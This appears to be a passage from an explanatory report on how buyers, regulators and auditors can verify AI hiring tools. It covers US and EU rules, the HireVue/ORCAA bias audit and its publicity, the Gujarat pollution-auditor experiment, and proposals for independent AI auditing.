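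Colorado's position has changed the most. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required both vendors and buyers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that a duty to avoid unequal effects compels speech, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal judge stayed enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and focuses on documentation from vendors, notices and explanations for the people affected, and human review of adverse decisions.

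*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, effective October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer liability provision in any state. The provision may change less than that suggests, because employers could hardly rely on such a defence before. Lin's 2024 order cites a 1978 Supreme Court case for the principle that employers can't avoid liability by delegating discrimination to someone else.

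### What the US government asks of its vendors

Few buyers have as much bargaining power as the federal government. In April 2025, the White House's budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on how agencies should use and buy AI.

M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Under the memorandum, an agency that can't get the source code, model or data must test in another way, for example by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The first method is more reliable, since a vendor that runs the test can see the questions and choose what to report. Agencies must also keep monitoring high-impact AI after they start using it.

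Under M-25-22, which covers contracts, agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Contracts must also let agencies monitor a tool's performance, and the memorandum encourages agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product they already use. It also calls for protection against lock-in, such as the right to take data and models elsewhere. Lock-in matters for verification because an agency that can't easily leave a vendor can do little about a bad test result.

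A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, lists the minimum documents that agencies should obtain when they buy large language models: the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, including bias evaluations and details of how the developer trained the model. But "bias" here mostly means political bias, because the memorandum carries out an executive order that tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor could supply every document on the minimum list without reporting selection rates by race or age. The order also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

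The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a tougher standard clause in March 2026. The clause would have made a vendor responsible for compliance by the developers of the models it builds on, which would have made it harder for the vendor to blame a developer for a fault in the underlying model. A small vendor might reasonably object that it can't make a large developer comply.

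### What the EU AI Act gives buyers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on every provider of a high-risk system, whoever the buyer is, and treats most tools for screening job applicants as high-risk. The duties for these tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. An employer that buys a CV ranker in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on these provisions, but it can copy them into a contract.

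Article 13 requires instructions for use that tell the buyer:

- the tool's purpose, and the level of accuracy against which the provider tested it;
- known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how it performs for particular groups, "when appropriate";
- relevant information about the training and test data, again when appropriate;
- how to interpret the output, and how people should oversee it;
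- any changes to the tool that the provider planned in advance.

The words "when appropriate" may be a large loophole. Reporting performance by sex, age and ethnicity seems plainly appropriate for a hiring tool, but a provider could say that it has no lawful or reliable data on ethnicity. The Act lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which weakens that excuse without removing it.

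Authorities can request a much fuller technical file, which buyers don't receive. They can also obtain the training data and, if other checks aren't enough, the source code, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product before sale. The buyer's accuracy figures therefore still come from the provider, which risks a fine if it gives false ones.

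Buyers also have duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, tell workers before using it on them, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would not cover two rounds of hiring for a graduate scheme that recruits once a year.

Since August 2025, one part of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation about the models' capabilities and limits to vendors that build on them. Those vendors don't have to pass the documentation on to their customers.

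| | US federal agency | Buyer under the EU AI Act, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | For language models, usage policy, model or system card, and user guidance | Instructions with accuracy figures, limits and risks |
| Test access | Agency must test high-impact tools, by queries if necessary | No right to test before buying |
| Change notices | Encouraged before new AI features go live | Planned changes described in advance; provider must warn buyers when it corrects a non-compliant system |
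| Audit rights | Contract must allow monitoring; anything more is negotiable | Authorities can inspect; the buyer can't unless its contract says so |
| What the vendor may withhold | Usually weights and other sensitive technical data | Technical file, source code and training data |

The American terms are better on testing and the European terms are better on documents, but neither gives the buyer a right to read the code. European public bodies can get closer to that right by using the EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which require the supplier to cooperate with an audit by the buyer or someone acting for it.

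### What private buyers can get

A private American employer starts with neither set of terms. Most of its rivals' contracts are confidential, so the evidence about what companies win in negotiation comes largely from disputes. The contracts that have surfaced are not encouraging. In one that Rite Aid accepted, the vendor promised nothing about accuracy. Hospitals will have to negotiate for facts that the federal health-software rule guaranteed them until this month. Even a well-advised buyer may get only a vendor's assurances about its process. In 2025, Workday announced two third-party accreditations for its "commitment to developing AI responsibly and transparently". An employer can't learn from such an accreditation how older applicants fared at its own company.

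Brian Patterson, a lawyer at Bracewell, told The Business Journals in 2025 that a tool which ranks or recommends applicants needs validation like any other selection test. He said most AI tools are black boxes, which makes the required bias testing "nearly impossible". An employer can calculate selection rates from its own applicants and the tool's outputs, so he is too pessimistic about that part of the testing. His claim is more accurate for validation, because the employer can't see what the score measures.

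The Workday litigation suggests that customers should seek a contract term requiring the vendor to export every score and recommendation in a usable form, since customers already own their applicants' data. Each record should include the date, the version of the tool and which features were on. Without these details, an employer could, like the plaintiffs, be unable to tell which of thousands of rejected applicants the software scored.

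The employer can also ask for:

- a test account where it can submit made-up applications, before signing and afterwards;
- notice before the vendor changes the model, prompt or scoring rules, and time to repeat the tests;
- results from a bias test that the vendor ran for customers, separate from any it ran for its lawyers;
- a promise to keep scores and test records for at least as long as applicants can sue.

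A vendor can grant all of these without revealing its code. A refusal would be informative, though a small employer may have to sign anyway.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Vendors have real reasons to limit access. Their trade secret argument is strongest for code and model weights, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for test results, because a competitor can't build a tool just from knowing its impact ratio for women over 40.

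Security can also justify withholding some details. If a hiring vendor published the exact phrases that raise a score, applicants would put them in their CVs. But that doesn't justify hiding an average error rate. Workday objected that handing over its customers' applicant data might break privacy laws. That concern is reasonable when a vendor is asked to release other companies' records, but it doesn't apply when an employer wants its own.

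The most persuasive objection to individual audit rights is the staff time they would take. If each of Workday's 11,500 customers sent an auditor who needed three days of Workday staff time, the audits would take 34,500 working days, or about 150 people working full time for a year. A vendor could sensibly offer one detailed, shared outside audit and let each customer test its own data. Exports and test accounts cost little to provide once the vendor has built them. The shared audit is harder to get right, because thousands of employers would depend on one auditor, whom the vendor would normally choose and pay.

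## HireVue and the question of who chooses and pays the auditor

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and tests to employers, published a shared audit of this kind. The company had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA was fairly candid about the limits of its report, which covered one use of the software, but HireVue publicised the report in broader terms. The best evidence on whether auditors in general favour the companies that pay them comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, since one disputed audit can't settle that question.

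### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made tests for students and other early-career applicants. They answered questions on a webcam and played games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as communication and problem solving. In the use case ORCAA studied, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants in person, rejected the lowest-ranked, and had someone review the rest.

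ORCAA examined whether the software gave applicants the scores they would have got from trained human reviewers or standard psychometric tests, and concluded that it did. It left out the custom tests HireVue builds to predict results such as sales at a particular employer, and it didn't examine whether the eight scores predict how well people do a job. If the human reviewers are poor judges of future employees, software that accurately reproduces their scores will also predict job performance poorly.

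ORCAA's audit consisted mostly of interviews. In April and May 2020, it asked HireVue's staff, one customer, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. It arranged their concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which were most serious, and listed steps to address them. ORCAA also read HireVue's documents on how it builds and tests its models, but it didn't look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

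The report describes how HireVue checks its own tests for bias. HireVue says it won't release a test if a group's impact ratio is clearly below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. If only one of these is true, it advises customers not to use the test to disqualify anyone. The rule treats 400 people, with at least 50 in each group, as a robust sample. Suppose 50% of 350 people from one group pass a test, and 38% of 50 people from another. The impact ratio is 0.76, but the gap isn't statistically significant (z = 1.6), so HireVue could release the test with that advice. The report doesn't give the impact ratio of any actual HireVue test, so a buyer can't learn from it how the company's products scored.

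The interviews did uncover a problem that a table of impact ratios might not have shown. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because they had too little content, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue found that very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause, and that minority candidates gave them more often. It confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them. This closed the gap in how often videos went to a person, but the report doesn't cover whether these candidates scored better or worse as a result.

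ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that it had taken HireVue's word on which fixes were complete.

### How HireVue described the result

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted that conclusion but inserted its own name before "assessments", which made a finding about one set of tests sound like a finding about the company's products. In the next sentence, HireVue did say that ORCAA had audited a test for early-career candidates, but HireVue called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Zuloaga (2021) also called the test representative in *Industry leadership*, published the same day.

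Readers couldn't easily compare the report with the press release. Engler (2021) wrote in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* that he had to agree not to share the report in any way before he could download it, so he couldn't quote the passages that contradicted the press release. A job applicant or a rival auditor would have faced the same condition.

Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the audit didn't support a claim that all HireVue's tests were unbiased, because it hadn't covered the products that had drawn the most criticism, including predictions of job performance. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, praised ORCAA's analysis but told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning the audit into marketing. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification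 course for AI auditors, called the reports on HireVue and pymetrics "a consulting gig", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). That seems unfair to the pymetrics audit, in which the auditors read the source code and tried to defeat the bias test.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit and said he was proud of the outcome, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Engler had read the report as showing that ORCAA proposed a broader audit. The report doesn't settle who wanted the narrower scope. It says only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, because difficult examples teach more.

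O'Neil said she could not comment. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results should be viewed in light of the lack of legal standards for audits. He suggested that companies should have to disclose audit reports the way they disclose financial statements.

HireVue and ORCAA also planned to keep working together, which gave the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Nothing in the report suggests that ORCAA softened its findings as a result, but outsiders cannot check.

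HireVue has since commissioned more audits. It reported that one by Landers Workforce Science found no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach, and its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that third parties routinely audit its tools. In 2021, Zuloaga had promised to publish the results of the other audits then under way. Such a promise helps buyers if the vendor makes it before seeing the results, because the vendor then has a harder time publishing only the good ones.

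### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

To find out whether auditors distort their findings to please clients, a researcher needs a second measurement of the same thing by someone without that incentive. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that included such measurements, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater.

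The state already required auditors to have qualifications and a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed a false report. Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

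The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- The auditor's fee, 45,000 rupees, came from a central pool and not from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These backchecks typically took place about ten days after the audit.
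- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare pollutants measured on different scales, the researchers expressed each gap in standard deviations:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{backcheck reading}}{\text{standard deviation of backcheck readings}}$$

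A gap of zero means the auditor and the backchecker agreed, and a negative gap means the auditor reported less pollution than the backchecker. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results, with some figures calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
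|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Average gap, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of particle readings in this range, low enough to pass without looking suspicious, and 7% above the limit. The backchecks found 19% in the range and 59% above the limit.

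The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but many readings still fell suspiciously close to the limit.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate also depended partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

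The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above it. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% above it.

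### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central pool might have achieved little if plants could still choose them, since auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Random assignment might have failed without backchecks, because a plant could have bribed whichever auditor arrived. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to reinforce one another.

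The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. The pollution levels that auditors reported under it fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in the second year. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after someone backchecked their work there, which suggests that fear of being caught mattered.

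The experiment gives better evidence that the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

AI auditors have much the same incentive, because a vendor can choose among them and one with a reputation for harsh reports may lose business. New York City's definition of an independent auditor doesn't prevent this, because it lets the vendor choose and pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for outside audits, though they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

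AI audits differ more from the Gujarat audits in what they measure. A Gujarat auditor and a backchecker could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare it with a fixed legal limit. An AI auditor often has to decide what to measure, and two honest auditors can reach different answers because one pools employers' results and the other doesn't. Some of the worst problems in AI audits also involve no false readings. ORCAA seems to have reported honestly on a narrow question. Even if it had been assigned at random and paid from a central pool, the outcome might have been the same if HireVue still set the scope and wrote the press release.

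Backchecks would probably work well for a standard calculation such as an impact ratio. A second auditor could recalculate the figures in a random 20% of New York's bias audits from the same data. This would catch the arithmetic errors and random numbers that researchers found in published audits there. An auditor who filed ten worthless audits would have an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of escaping every check. But to catch a vendor that had left out unfavourable applicants, the second auditor would have to get the records from employers and compare them with the vendor's export.

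Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. A bad result in a New York bias audit carries no penalty, so a more honest audit there might change the published figures without changing the software. A more honest audit could still help an employer choose between vendors if the employer saw comparable results from each.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder with complex systems. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor who needs time to learn a client's business may have to stay with that client for more than a year. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, whereas an AI auditor who understands hospital alarms may know little about hiring.

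### Proposals for choosing and supervising auditors

Many AI auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people a system might harm. They also want formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. Auditors would benefit from a law that makes companies hire them, but publication and accreditation would expose their work to criticism.

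Raji, Xu and colleagues focus more on outsiders whom the company hasn't invited. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), they draw on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and propose a national system for reporting incidents, a board to oversee auditors, and protected access for auditors the board approves. Incident reports would help auditors choose targets that a vendor might not want examined. Raji told The Markup that auditors who work without access to the code may risk breaking computer-access laws, so protected access matters too.

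Brookings sets out stricter conditions for a hiring audit. The auditor should examine a representative set of models, have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and generally not assume that the company is acting in good faith. The company should pay before it sees the results and have no other financial relationship with the auditor. Pymetrics' contract with Northeastern University met some of these conditions, since the payments didn't depend on the findings. HireVue's audit wouldn't have met the access condition, and Brookings suggests that under clear standards it might count as a case study instead of an audit.

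Brundage and colleagues, led by the institute AVERI, propose four assurance levels that would let readers see how much checking an audit involved. The levels are for frontier AI companies, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests several versions of one system and interviews key staff | The company conceals something, or doesn't follow its written policies |
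| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some internal tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; perhaps millions of dollars a year | Can examine any system or decision and monitors continuously | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps millions of dollars a year | Adds unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

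ORCAA's audit would not reach even the lowest level, because it didn't test the system. This is partly because of money, since the lowest level would cost roughly three to six times the grant that pymetrics paid Northeastern, which few small vendors could afford. But a vendor or buyer could borrow the idea of labelling each audit with what it might have missed.

Brundage and colleagues don't insist that someone other than the audited company pay until the third level. At the second level, they require safeguards such as disclosed contract terms, a waiting period before auditors can take jobs at companies they audit, and revenue from more than one source. Since they don't consider the third level feasible yet, vendor payment would remain acceptable for now. They list insurers, regulators, customers and an industry levy as other possible funding sources, but say there is too little evidence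 to recommend any of them.

They see particular promise in insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. This could work well for a hospital tool whose mistakes lead to large claims. It seems less suited to hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know the software was at fault, and an insurer has little reason to look for harms that won't lead to claims.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of public companies. But Brookings says that board has made little use of its powers.

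Some state legislators have proposed licensing private verifiers. As first drafted, California's SB 813 of 2025 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. This defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but it could also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier. Gujarat's auditors had licences they could lose, yet under the old system they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. A licensing law would therefore probably need to require random checks of the verifiers' work and have someone other than the developer assign the verifiers.

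### What security and management certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about their AI with certificates that cover something else. ORCAA noted in its report that HireVue had undergone a SOC 2 Type 2 examination and held ISO 27001 certification, both of which concern information security. Some of the people ORCAA interviewed had worried that a breach might expose candidates' videos. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances on this point, writing that cybersecurity was not its expertise.

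A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can open customer files and how staff respond to a breach. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Processing integrity means that a system processes data completely and correctly as intended, so a CV ranker could meet that standard and still give women lower scores for no good reason.

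ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how the organisation monitors and corrects its systems. A certificate means that an outside body has checked this management system against the standard. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, so a certificate is evidence about a vendor's process, not about measured scores or results in use.

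| Document | What it supports | What the buyer still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Security controls worked during the stated period | Which products and controls did it cover, and what exceptions did the accountant find? |
| ISO 27001 | The company has a system for managing information security | Does the certificate cover the product being bought? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a system for managing AI | What did its own tests of this product find? |

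These documents are still useful. A hospital has good reason to care whether a vendor protects patients' records, and a company that assigns someone to monitor its models is more likely to notice when one fails. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security audits as mature, but say that checks on risks specific to AI, such as attacks designed to fool a model, are much less developed. The vendor normally chooses and pays for all three kinds of check, so the same conflict of interest arises.

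### The case for letting vendors pay

Having the vendor pay for an audit has advantages. One audit can serve thousands of customers, none of whom could justify the full cost alone. The vendor also knows the system best and can give its auditor access to code, documents and staff that an uninvited auditor would never get. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing firm, told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms did this work, so buyers might struggle to find a good auditor themselves.

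An invited auditor can also get things fixed. By the time ORCAA's report came out, HireVue had clarified its instructions to candidates, made its scores less sensitive to the exact words they used, and arranged free practice tests through college career centres. No law required HireVue to commission the audit, and ORCAA thought it deserved credit for doing so. If every voluntary audit led to bad publicity, fewer companies would volunteer, and many already refuse. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about.

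These arguments are much stronger for letting the vendor pay than for letting it choose the auditor, set the scope and control publication. In Gujarat, plants have paid a fixed cost for their audits since 2015, while the regulator's software assigns the auditors at random, according to J-PAL. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The plants could not refuse these terms, because the law already required the audits.

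AI vendors can usually refuse a randomly chosen auditor, and HireVue probably would if only one employer asked. But a group of large customers could agree on a list of qualified firms, write one set of tests, and have the vendor pay a fixed fee into a fund that assigns the work. The customers would also need the right to read the full report and quote from it. Some vendors might prefer this to answering separate questions from every customer, especially if their competitors had to take the same test.
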